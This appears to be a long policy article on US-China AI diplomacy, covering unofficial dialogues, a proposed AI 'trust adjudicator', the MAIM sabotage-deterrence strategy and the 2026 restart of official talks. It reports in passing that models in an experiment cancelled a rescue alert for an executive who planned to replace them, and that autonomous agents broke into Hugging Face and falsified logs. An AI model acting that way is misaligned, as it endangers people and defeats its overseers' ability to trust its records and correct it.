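| Published output | Short notices, no recommendations | Joint recommendations to both governments |

A group that publishes nothing can discuss ideas that would embarrass both governments, whereas delegates who have to sign a public document may agree only on what is safe to sign. But secrecy also prevents anyone outside the CPIFA dialogue from judging whether it achieved anything.

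Several channels were still active in 2026. In July, Brookings wrote that mutual interest, rather than mutual trust, had sustained its talks with Tsinghua. In August, the Asia Society and Chinese government agencies took part in a track 1.5 dialogue with AI on its agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), a summary of a Chinese state television report. That series also began in 2023, the year Kissinger died, but the summary does not link it to him.

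### Mundie's message to the hawks

Friedman published a version of the idea in December 2024, before he gave Mundie credit for it. His column *What I Learned Most From My Trip to China* called for a new Shanghai Communiqué, under which the two countries would put algorithms into all AI systems to stop criminals and terrorists from using them for destruction and to stop the systems from turning on people by themselves. In his 2025 column, Friedman wrote that he had relied heavily on Mundie's thinking and considered him a partner in forming the thesis.

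They told the hawks in both capitals that "you are the delusional ones" if they thought the two countries could safely be so hostile to each other. Their argument is mostly about trade. Washington tried to force the sale of TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, because it collected Americans' data and might influence them. They argue that once AI is in cars, pacemakers and power grids, every product will raise the same suspicion. Friedman asks whether an American would accept the world's best artificial hip if it were Chinese and kept learning about his body. In March 2025 he told Chinese economists that without some basis for trust, by 2030 America would be able to sell China only soybeans, and China would be able to sell America only soy sauce.

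This argument is better suited to hawks than most of Kissinger's were. Friedman and Mundie accept that each country wants to be first to reach superintelligence, AI smarter than any human, and that neither will slow its companies down much. They want the two governments to keep competing but cooperate on one shared mechanism, and to shut out countries that refuse to use it. But the threat is weakest against the hawks it is aimed at, because many of them want the United States to buy less Chinese technology and might welcome a world in which Americans refuse Chinese smart devices.

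### How would the "trust adjudicator" work?

Mundie's mechanism is a "trust adjudicator," which Friedman compares to a referee inside every AI-enabled system. It checks every action that a person or the machine starts before the system carries it out. Mundie thinks AI has to do this because human regulators are too slow.

The adjudicator starts with the written laws of the country where the device is operating. Neither country would have to adopt the other's laws, though they would overlap a lot, since every major economy prohibits murder, theft and fraud. If no law applies, the adjudicator turns to what Mundie calls *doxa*, a Greek term for widely shared beliefs, such as honesty and respect for human life. A robot about to tear up a neighbor's lawn, to use Friedman's example, would presumably stop at the first check, because the law prohibits damaging other people's property. If it was about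 to tell its owner a harmless lie, it might pass the first check and fail the second.

Mundie has tried a small part of this. He and some colleagues trained a language model on 200 fables from two countries to see whether it could pick up basic moral reasoning, as a child does from stories. Friedman reports that the experiment "showed promise, Mundie said," but doesn't give a test or a score, or name the two countries.

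Mundie wants three working groups, like those of nuclear arms control, to build the actual system. One would apply it to different models and platforms, another would draft laws, and the third would persuade other countries to join. Washington and Beijing would then tell the world that anyone who wanted to trade or connect with their AI systems had to comply.

### What is doubtful about it?

The adjudicator has to be more reliable than the system it monitors, and an experiment Friedman cites suggests how hard that would be. Researchers working with Anthropic told AI models that an executive planned to replace them and was now trapped in a room with deadly oxygen and temperature levels. More than half of the models canceled the rescue alert, although the researchers had told them to cancel only false alarms. If a model can disregard an instruction that simple, a second model trained in a similar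 way may not apply an entire legal code faithfully. Much of the law also depends on facts that a device can't observe, such as whether a bank transfer is a gift or the proceeds of fraud.

The adjudicator would not settle the question of the hip either, because it needs some of the trust it is supposed to create. An American who distrusts the Chinese software in his hip would have to trust a second piece of software there. Engineers from both countries could examine the adjudicator's code together, but the buyer would still need to know that the manufacturer had installed that version and not changed it later.

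The criminals Friedman describes could avoid the adjudicator more easily than manufacturers could. He warns that someone with an open-source model could poison a region's seeds, but anyone who can download a model and run it on his own computers can also run it without the adjudicator. A trade rule that can keep uncertified cars out of a port does little about software already on the internet.

Using each country's own laws avoids one dispute but creates another, because China punishes political speech that the US constitution protects. An American assistant sold in China would have to refuse to help with that speech. American companies already have to choose whether to comply with such laws abroad, but the adjudicator would build obedience to the local government into every device. Reiss had raised a similar worry about *Genesis*.

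Friedman calls the plan an arms control regime, but he does not say whether armies would have to install the adjudicator. Unless they did, it would not cover the automated weapons that Kissinger feared most. But installing it would give a machine a veto over each army's weapons, based on criminal laws that were not written for war. Mundie's principle that only AI can regulate AI is also hard to reconcile with Kissinger's insistence in *The Age of AI* that humans keep final responsibility for using advanced weapons.

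A more modest version might work, such as a joint standard for a few kinds of traded product and a short list of actions that both countries prohibit. This would resemble aviation regulation more than nuclear arms control. Aviation regulators in the two countries already recognize some of each other's safety approvals without sharing political values. Even a modest agreement would be slow to negotiate, since American officials told Friedman that the 17-word Lima sentence on nuclear weapons took months. He and Mundie admit that a shared system of trust may be impossible, and ask anyone with a better idea to come forward.

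### A narrower case in 2026

By May 2026, Mundie was asking for much less. In *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe* (2026), which Friedman wrote for The New York Times the week before Trump met Xi in Beijing, Mundie focuses on cyberattacks and does not mention the adjudicator. He says the two countries have planted malicious software in each other's networks for years, but each held back because the other could turn out its lights in return. He compares this to nuclear deterrence.

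New AI systems that can find and exploit software flaws by themselves upset that balance, because they could give the same ability to a small group that has little money or expertise and may have no power grid of its own to lose. Anthropic and OpenAI had limited access to their newest models for this reason, and Friedman expected Chinese companies to have similar models soon. Mundie wanted the two countries to lead in controlling who gets these systems and in building defenses, "if only on this narrow issue."

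This is easier to defend than the adjudicator because it doesn't require a shared moral code, and each country would have its own reasons to protect its hospitals and banks whether or not the other kept its word. Friedman also wanted to bring in seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which addresses Kissinger and Allison's problem that presidents do not build AI. Mundie may also have had some reason to expect a hearing, since he told Friedman in 2025 that he often sensed the Chinese were far more worried about AI's dangers than many people in American industry or government. The Americans reported the opposite from Geneva, perhaps because Mundie was talking to different people, such as Zeng Yi, or because his counterparts told him what they thought he wanted to hear.

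Mundie compares the moment to 1972, when Nixon and Mao could cooperate because the Soviet Union was a problem for both of them. The difference is that American and Chinese companies are themselves building the AI systems that pose the common problem now, and both governments have a use for those systems against each other. Each government would like the other to keep such tools away from criminals, but neither has offered to give them up.

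## Did Eric Schmidt push for rivalry with China or for talks?

Eric Schmidt pushed for both, sometimes in the same month. Since 2019 he has told Washington that China's progress in AI threatens American security, and told Chinese listeners that their country is a competitor, not an enemy. Kissinger also wanted the United States to stay strong while it talked. But unlike Kissinger, Schmidt campaigned to keep advanced chips from China, and in 2025 he co-wrote a strategy that relies more on threats of sabotage than on agreement.

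### The commission, 2018 to 2021

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Schmidt chaired it until it closed in 2021. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, was his vice chair, and the other commissioners included senior executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In its interim report of November 5, 2019, quoted by Quartz, the commission wrote that developments in AI "cannot be separated from the emerging strategic competition with China."

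Schmidt opposed a complete break with China, but more often he warned about the country. While he chaired the commission, he said that the United States would hurt its own innovation by barring cooperation with Chinese researchers, according to ASPI ICPC's *Ex-Google chief warns of need for AI co-operation with China*, a news digest from an Australian security institute. In August 2020 he called possible Chinese leadership in AI a security threat, as Vanian (2020) reported in *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China's "high-tech authoritarianism"*, and he wanted Washington to spend billions of dollars more on research.

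The commission's final report, published in March 2021, was about 750 pages long. Much of it was based on the judgment that China could soon overtake the United States in AI, according to The Wire China's *The Bridge Builder* (2022). The commissioners wanted the federal government to double its spending on non-defense AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. They also wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips, and to work with the Netherlands and Japan to keep the best chipmaking machines out of China.

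Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told The Wire China that most government reports go on a shelf, but "this is not one of those reports." Washington imposed its chip controls nineteen months after the report, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan also restricted sales of chipmaking machines. Other people had been asking for the same measures, so the commission was not solely responsible for them.

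The same report also recommended talks with China. The commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because they didn't trust Russia or China to obey one. But they wanted Washington to affirm publicly that only humans could authorize the use of nuclear weapons, to seek the same commitment from Beijing and Moscow, and to discuss with China how AI might destabilize a crisis. Biden and Xi affirmed the nuclear principle in Lima more than three years later, and it was the most specific thing they agreed on about AI.

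### The emails about Beijing

Two weeks after the interim report came out, Schmidt flew to Beijing. The Tech Transparency Project used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain government emails about his preparations, and made them public in April 2024 in *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*.

The emails date from September 2019, two months before the interim report. An employee of Schmidt's private venture fund, Schmidt Futures, wrote to one of the commission's research directors to ask about "possible engagements" on AI that Schmidt might have "in a personal capacity" in China that November. The employee copied in Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director. The research director answered the same day that they would be "happy to help out." The Schmidt Futures employee then assigned tasks, including writing a page on interesting companies in Beijing and following up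 with past government contacts.

Schmidt's private office asked the commission's staff for help with a personal trip, and the staff agreed. The emails don't show whom the staff recommended, whether anyone finished the tasks, or whether Schmidt met anyone as a result. The government blacked out the names of the people who received the tasks, so some of them may have worked for Schmidt rather than the commission.

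The distinction matters legally because Schmidt counted as a special government employee, and Justice Department rules bar such employees from asking subordinates to spend official time on private business. Campaign for Accountability's *Tech Transparency Project Uncovers New Ties Between Eric Schmidt and Chinese AI* (2024), a press release from the watchdog that runs the project, says only that he "may have" used the staff improperly. Schmidt Futures did not respond to the investigators, and Schmidt's non-profit, set up after the commission, declined to comment.

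Nobody has published his full agenda, but the investigators reconstructed part of it. He dined with Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who was by then investing in Chinese AI companies. He also held a public conversation at Yale's center in Beijing with Neil Shen of the investment firm Sequoia Capital China. Later, in 2023, a House committee investigated Shen's firm for backing companies that the committee linked to human rights abuses and China's military.

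Schmidt also met Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who headed CISS, the Tsinghua center that had begun its AI dialogue with Brookings the month before. Kissinger was in Beijing that week too, and he and Schmidt joined Fu at another event. According to the center's own summary, Schmidt told Fu that Americans ought to see China as a competitor rather than an enemy, and let it develop AI technology and applications.

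The Tech Transparency Project treats the trip as evidence that Schmidt was courting the industry he warned about. The meetings with Lee and Shen fit that, but the meeting with Fu, which Kissinger also attended, looks much more like track two diplomacy. Schmidt was still a poor fit for track two as the term is normally used, because he was chairing a government commission on the subject he was discussing. Fu had reason to wonder whether she was hearing his opinion or Washington's.

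### His investments in China and in Anthropic

In 2019 a foundation that Schmidt and his wife control put nearly $17 million into a feeder fund for Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm. Hillhouse had invested in Alibaba and Baidu and led a funding round for Yitu, whose facial recognition technology Chinese police use. It had also set up a $150 million AI fund with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Two years later, the commission's final report called Hillhouse a "$60 billion behemoth" in a discussion of the competition facing the West. The foundation still held more than $16 million in the feeder fund when the investigators checked its latest tax filing. Another Schmidt foundation had owned shares in Tencent and Alibaba, according to Bloomberg.

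These holdings are embarrassing for someone who told Congress to worry about Chinese AI, but they are weak evidence that money shaped his views. The sum was tiny beside his fortune of well over $10 billion, and he held it through two layers of funds. He also campaigned to cut off the supply of chips to Chinese AI, which someone who wanted to profit from it would be unlikely to do.

His American investments, by contrast, gave him a financial interest in rivalry. Anthropic listed him among the investors in its first large funding round, in May 2021, two months after the commission's final report, but didn't say how much he invested. Public money for AI research and limits on Chinese competitors would both help a company like Anthropic. The Tech Transparency Project says his investments in American AI companies raised conflict-of-interest questions while he was lobbying for public funding.

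These investments could affect how each side sees him as an intermediary, though neither set proves that he argued in bad faith. A Chinese official could suspect him of protecting American companies, and an American hawk could suspect him of protecting Chinese ones.

### A project with Kissinger's name on it

In 2021, when the commission's mandate ended, Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) to continue its work privately. It hired at least a dozen of the commission's staff, including Bajraktari, who became its head. The name recalls the Special Studies Project, which the Rockefeller family funded in the 1950s and Kissinger directed. Bajraktari said that Schmidt and Kissinger liked this model because of its "focus on a competitor."

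So Kissinger lent his name to Schmidt's work on rivalry with China, and Schmidt lent his to Kissinger's work on talks. In November of that year he, Schmidt and Huttenlocher published *The Age of AI*, in which they asked rival powers to discuss their red lines. A month later, when Kissinger was publicly calling for talks with China to begin soon, Schmidt told an interviewer that Washington should wait "until something bad happens" before regulating AI. "Trust me, China is not busy stopping things because of regulation," he said.

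In 2023 Schmidt opposed a six-month pause in AI development because it would "simply benefit China," and in May he told the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party that the future of free societies was at stake. Kissinger and Allison also rejected the pause, but they wanted talks with Xi, while Schmidt's warnings to Congress that spring focused on staying ahead of China.

*Genesis*, published under Schmidt's name and others' after Kissinger's death, proposed a US-China protocol on managing the dangers of AI. Four months later, Schmidt put his name to a much harder position.

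### How does deterrence by sabotage work?

In March 2025, Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI. By superintelligence they mean AI far better than people at almost every mental task. They summarize the paper as a framework of "deterrence, nonproliferation, and competitiveness" (quoted in Nolan, 2025).

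They start with a country that is close to building superintelligence. If it kept control of the system, it could develop weapons so quickly that its rivals would be as helpless as the Aztecs were against the conquistadors. If it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Other powerful states would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and because every government could foresee this, none would dare make an open bid for dominance. The three men call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

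Sabotage could begin with covert operations to spoil a model's training and escalate to physical attacks on data centers. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives several reasons to think sabotage would work. Advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years.

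The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds the next. That could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close. The paper recommends that governments tell each other in advance what would provoke them, agree on a ladder of responses that starts with mild ones, and avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that a rival panics.

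Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to attack first because of what its rival is building. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program.

The strategy's other parts are more conventional. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips and the most dangerous models away from terrorists, who might use them to make biological weapons or attack power grids. Competitiveness means bringing AI into the economy and the armed forces, and making more chips in the United States, which gets most of its most advanced chips from Taiwan.

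Hawks did not like everything in the paper. In November 2024 a congressional advisory commission had recommended a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches or surpasses people. Schmidt and his co-authors advised against it, arguing that China would notice the project and respond.

### What is left of Kissinger's arms control?

The nonproliferation part and the idea that rivals should know each other's red lines come almost directly from *The Age of AI*. On verification, Schmidt's later paper goes further than Kissinger ever did. Hendrycks and Khoja mention two of its methods: technology that confirms where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centers.

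Kissinger and Allison's plan began with a private conversation between the presidents. The 2025 strategy begins with each side having the ability to wreck the other's work, and they talk mainly so that neither misunderstands when the other would use it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty. Washington could adopt such a policy without asking Beijing for anything.

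The strategy also works against Kissinger's aim of gaining time for decisions in a crisis. A government that has to stop a recursion before it produces superintelligence doesn't know how long it has to act. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion would take months or years, which would leave time to respond, but the critic they were answering thought it might take days or weeks.

A defender of Schmidt could fairly reply that Kissinger's arms control always rested on threats. He negotiated missile limits with a Soviet Union that had thousands of nuclear warheads, and Moscow took the talks seriously because of those warheads. On this view, Schmidt only described the threats that would make an agreement on AI worth keeping. But Kissinger relied on threats to retaliate, and each side's forces could survive a first strike. Under MAIM, AI projects have to stay vulnerable, so each side always has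 a reason to strike early.

### Would anyone believe the threat?

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, and two colleagues made the most serious case against the strategy, which he repeated in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He thinks the threat isn't credible because neither country could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and neither would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war. He also sees no obvious moment to attack, because superintelligence will probably come in many small steps and unevenly across fields. Each side would therefore watch the other with near paranoia, in what he and his colleagues called "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

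Hendrycks and Khoja replied to the RAND critics in September 2025, without Schmidt or Wang. They argued that the danger of a mistaken attack comes from the race to superintelligence, not from their strategy. States would be tempted to strike with or without a written doctrine, so it is better to have agreed signals and a ladder of milder steps. They also denied that deterrence needs a precise threshold. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a military response, yet no rival has taken the grid down.

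They then argued that deterrence is "an organic pathway toward cooperation." They wrote that wary rivals won't accept a voluntary halt unless each can detect and stop cheating, and that governments won't build the means to do that until they have a strong reason.

The reply is right that Chinese leaders would consider sabotage, whatever Schmidt had written, if they believed an American company was about to give Washington permanent military dominance. It is less convincing on the trigger. Companies already use AI to help with AI research, and its share of the work can grow a little every month, so an outside observer would struggle to say when the research became "fully autonomous." The power grid is a poor comparison because everyone would know if it failed.

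*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more sympathetic to deterrence than Mazarr is, because deterrence would slow both sides down instead of speeding them up. But it warns that the effect would be temporary. If AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of ballistic missiles would remain, making deterrence dangerously unstable.

That is a particular problem for Schmidt, because the nonproliferation part of his own strategy asks companies to secure their models against theft, and some of that security would keep out Chinese saboteurs as well as terrorists. The two aims don't contradict each other completely, since a company could guard its models against thieves without putting its data center under a mountain. But every improvement in cybersecurity would remove some of the milder steps from the ladder.

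Mazarr's alternative resembles Kissinger's plan more closely than MAIM does. He wants the two governments to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to coordinate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He also wants the United States to keep investing in AI and make its infrastructure much harder to damage. He admits that promises alone would not be enough, since the two countries trust each other so little.

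### Shanghai, July 2025

Four months after the paper appeared, Schmidt spoke at the opening of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. China Daily's *In the AI age, what will shape the future* (2025) describes a "fireside chat" between him and Harry Shum, a former executive vice president of Microsoft. Three days earlier, the Trump administration had published an AI plan called "Winning the Race."

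Chinese outlets and officials reported much more conciliatory remarks from Schmidt. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *How can China and the US shape the future of AI together* (2025) says he was optimistic about building trust from the ground up. According to a press release from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC, 2025), he said the most pressing problem in governing AI was the lack of consensus on who defines the boundaries of its use.

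Yicai's *Google Ex-CEO Eric Schmidt Urges Global Cooperation on AI Rules* (2025) gives the most specific account of Schmidt's remarks. He said that the parties needed to reach a clear consensus through discussion and must settle whether AI may control weapons, replicate itself or learn autonomously. These questions closely resemble the dangers listed in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he co-wrote in March and which argued that a rival's move to autonomous AI research would justify sabotage. In July he told an audience in Shanghai that everyone should agree on limits to autonomous learning.

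The two statements can be consistent. A threat to sabotage a project works only if the other side knows what would trigger the sabotage, so someone who believes in MAIM has good reason to discuss boundaries in Shanghai. The Chinese reports do not mention sabotage, and it is not clear whether Schmidt or his hosts left it out.

### Washington in May 2026, San Francisco in October

Schmidt sounded quite different in Washington the next year. At a May 2026 event run by SCSP, he said that he and other members of the government had worked very hard to keep AI chips out of China, according to *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. He said the policy had seemed to work but was now starting to fail, and that Chinese engineers had built top models on weaker hardware, including Huawei's Ascend chips. A year earlier he had thought China was one or two years behind, but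 the latest analysis put it less than six months behind.

He also said he liked America having a real competitor but disliked China's focus on open-source AI, because it put the technology largely beyond the control of America or anyone else. China Daily's report from Shanghai had included praise for open-source models for bringing new vitality to AI, but it attributed the praise to business leaders in general, not to Schmidt alone.

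The complaint is serious because nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released. A deal between Washington and Beijing to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands would therefore come too late for models that Chinese companies had already released. American companies release open models as well. Schmidt framed the problem first as a loss of American control, which is unlikely to persuade Beijing.

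On October 22, 2026, Schmidt spoke at the Masters of Scale summit in San Francisco. According to China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026), he said that the gap between American and Chinese AI was about six months, that China had advantages in cost and speed of deployment, and that most countries would probably use Chinese models. He added that the competition was not zero-sum, that China was not America's enemy, and that the two sides should talk rationally and cooperate. The source is a short video caption from a state newspaper, which had good reason to choose his friendliest remarks. However, the remarks match what the Tsinghua center recorded him saying to Fu Ying seven years earlier.

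### Are the two roles consistent?

The best case for Schmidt is that his position has hardly changed. He told Fu in 2019 that China was a competitor, not an enemy, and was still saying so in 2026. In between, he chaired a commission that wanted both a lead in chips and a nuclear understanding with Beijing, much as Washington had dealt with Moscow in the Cold War. Chinese officials knew his record when they gave him a prominent place in Shanghai. A visitor with influence over American policy is more useful to them than one who only wishes them well, and if Schmidt said an agreement was in America's interest, a hawk would find it harder to call him naive.

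Schmidt also has reasons to press for talks that he lacked in 2021. If the American lead has shrunk to six months and the controls are failing, the United States has less to lose by negotiating. China may also be more willing to negotiate, if Beijing does prefer to discuss limits once it has caught up.

The case against Schmidt is that he said different things to different audiences. In Congress he described a contest over the future of free societies, and in Beijing he reportedly said that America should allow China to develop AI. The commission then recommended keeping China two generations behind in the chips it would need. Schmidt could have believed in both competition and talks, but it is hard to see how both recommendations could be sincere unless "develop" meant something well short of the best systems. The center's summary may have simplified his words.

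Schmidt's push for rivalry also conflicted with his push for talks over chips. By his own account, he had worked hard for the export controls that the Chinese delegates complained about in Geneva. The Biden administration made the decisions, so he can't have caused those talks to fail by himself, but he did more than most private citizens to create the grievance that Kissinger's project ran into.

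Schmidt probably wanted talks sincerely but cared more about the American lead in AI. He doesn't seem to have said which controls, if any, he would relax in return for an agreement.

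## Did the unofficial channel matter when Trump and Xi restarted AI talks in 2026?

The unofficial channel probably didn't matter much. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart official talks on AI, and American officials said the reason was alarm over Mythos, a new model from Anthropic. None of them seems to have publicly credited a private intermediary. Some items the two governments later put on their agenda resemble proposals by experts in the unofficial dialogues, but officials had been discussing the main item, an emergency channel, since 2023.

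### How Mythos changed Washington's mind

Jake Sullivan advised the incoming Trump team to continue the Biden-era dialogue, but his advice had no effect for sixteen months. He told the Los Angeles Times that the new administration's view was "far more laissez-faire." During that time, according to Geopolitechs, the two governments' dealings on AI were mostly about chip export controls and access to computing power.

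Chinese experts continued to call for official talks and cooperation on AI. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), an issue of a newsletter on AI safety in China, lists some of their appeals. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official dialogue to be revived. In February, at the Munich Security Conference, Fu Ying, whom Schmidt and Kissinger had met in Beijing in 2019, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI. Washington does not appear to have responded to either appeal.

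Then Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company withheld it from general release. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over Mythos had prompted quiet discussions between Washington and Beijing before Trump's trip. On May 10, a senior administration official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel with China on AI like those it already had in other fields, but had not yet decided how formal it should be.

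Some independent evidence suggests that people in China shared the alarm. On May 13, the day Trump's visit began, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank close to the security services, published an essay that cited Mythos as an example of how fast the risks were growing. Daniel Remler, the former State Department official who had been in Geneva, said many Chinese technologists were impressed by the model "to the point of despair."

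Most policy specialists in Washington still opposed formal talks. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that week that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. A month earlier, the White House science office had accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, or train cheaper models on their answers. So the decision to talk came from the president and a few people around him. Track two participants mostly know former officials, scholars and mid-level staff, the people Mehta said were opposed.

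### The Beijing summit and Bessent's role

Trump visited China from May 13 to 15. On May 19 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that Trump and Xi had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House made no formal announcement at first. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails but that it was "a little hard" to impose them while the two countries were competing. He mostly talked about how far ahead he thought America was, and said that Xi had been surprised to hear it.

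Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite. In a CNBC interview that Geopolitechs transcribed, he said that "the two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking" and would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals, from obtaining the most powerful models. He called the planned talks one of the three most important achievements of the trip.

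The Chinese announcement gave no agenda. Before the summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had suggested that the two countries "check brakes before setting off," a phrase that could cover much more than keeping AI models away from terrorists.

Bessent justified the talks by saying that the Chinese were "substantially behind" but had a very advanced AI industry, so Washington was in a position to talk and needed to. Kissinger and Allison had also wanted to negotiate from an American lead. Beijing was expected to refuse to negotiate until it had caught up, but in 2026 it agreed to talk about AI while it was behind. It has not yet agreed to limit anything.

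Treasury secretaries don't usually lead talks on dangerous technology, but Bessent already ran the trade negotiations with Vice Premier He Lifeng, and the two governments added AI to those talks. This matters for the unofficial channel because Kissinger's circle had its best connections in the foreign ministry, directly and through CPIFA. When AI talks resumed, an economic official led them for China instead, though the foreign ministry still announced the results.

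The arrangement also puts the people who bargain over chips and rare earths in charge of AI safety. They could turn a meeting about safety into one about export controls even more easily than the Chinese diplomats did in Geneva, or trade concessions on one subject for concessions on the other.

### Did a first round meet before November?

The unofficial channel did matter, judging by the official statements. Bessent said in May that talks could start within four to eight weeks, or by mid-July. They began in September, when Bessent and He Lifeng met in the United States for the eighth round of trade consultations, on the weekend before Xi's state visit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported the exchanges on September 21. Three days later, He Yadong, a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry, said the two sides had held their "first dialogue"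 on AI under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Taiwan's United Daily News reported that Bessent and He Lifeng chaired it together.

The teams met in September, before the presidents had formally created the dialogue, so reports that start from the summit treat November as the beginning. But both governments announced after the summit that the "next" exchange would come by November, which implies that they counted the September one. Some headlines dropped the qualification about the trade mechanism, which is in the Commerce Ministry's Chinese wording as quoted by Yicai. The first official dialogue of any kind was in Geneva in 2024.

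Neither government has published what the teams said in September. Bessent called the weekend's meeting on trade and AI "very successful," according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026), but he was speaking days before a summit he wanted to go well.

### The Super Intelligence Dialogue and the incident channel

Xi was in Washington from September 23 to 25. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz 2026, Axios) summarizes the fact sheet that the White House released late on the last night. The two countries would create a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, and a separate channel for communicating about incidents. The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese foreign ministry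 went on calling it AI. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, compares the two governments' statements and finds them otherwise similar.

That is a better match than the two accounts of Woodside. Beijing had also agreed to a channel on runaway AI, a danger its delegates in Geneva had found too abstract to discuss.

Events over the summer had made the risk from AI agents less abstract. In July, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes both incidents. In May, Bessent had talked about keeping models away from non-state actors. By September, according to the Arabic news site Arab48, he was also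 talking to the Chinese about agents that behave in ways nobody intended.

The argument for a channel is that a government could mistake an accident for an attack. If an American company's AI agent accidentally got into a Chinese power company's network, Beijing would need to know quickly whether Washington had sent it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, said it is unclear how either government would currently reassure the other.

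The fact sheet did not settle who would answer the phone, which agency would run the channel or what would count as an incident. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before they told each other. He also thought the channel would need technical staff. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and said that anything touching nuclear command systems should reach the two leaders quickly. A government might also hesitate to report an accident that revealed how capable its companies' unreleased systems were, as Kissinger worried in 2019.

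### What happened in November?

On the evening of November 10, Bessent spoke in New York at the sixtieth anniversary dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs several of the track two dialogues with China. Ambassador Xie also spoke, according to Ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state report, quotes him as saying that the new dialogue began "at President Trump's direction." The dinner was a good occasion to thank private go-betweens, but the published extracts contain no such thanks. However, a cabinet secretary would be expected to credit the president whatever role they had played.

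Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions."

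If Bessent's wording was exact, this goes well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account is weaker. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as saying that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control." Xi may have meant AI used by armies, by companies or by both. The Czech news site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry named no limits on military systems, and asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. An army that wanted to automate its weapons could accept the second rule without changing much.

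The pledge came during another fight over chips. Days before the meeting, Washington had added restrictions on Chinese access to advanced computing, including the rental of processors in data centers abroad, and China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures. In the *Straits Times* article "Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row", Natixis economist Alicia Garcia Herrero explains Xi's unusual warmth in Shenzhen as an attempt to stop further controls. The Chinese readout nevertheless promised more cooperation on AI. The talks survived a new round of chip controls, which is a real change after Geneva.

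The leaders' meeting was apparently separate from the formal November round. United Daily News reported that the two sides had set that round for November 27, and on November 24 Caixin still described it as upcoming in a caption to a commentary by Gilad Abiri. It is unclear whether the formal round took place.

### Can anyone show that an intermediary helped?

Unofficial contacts were not enough to restart the talks. The CPIFA group and the digital economy dialogue both met in 2025, and Zhao and Fu made their appeals early in 2026, but the White House was uninterested throughout. A few weeks of worry about Mythos then led to the restart.

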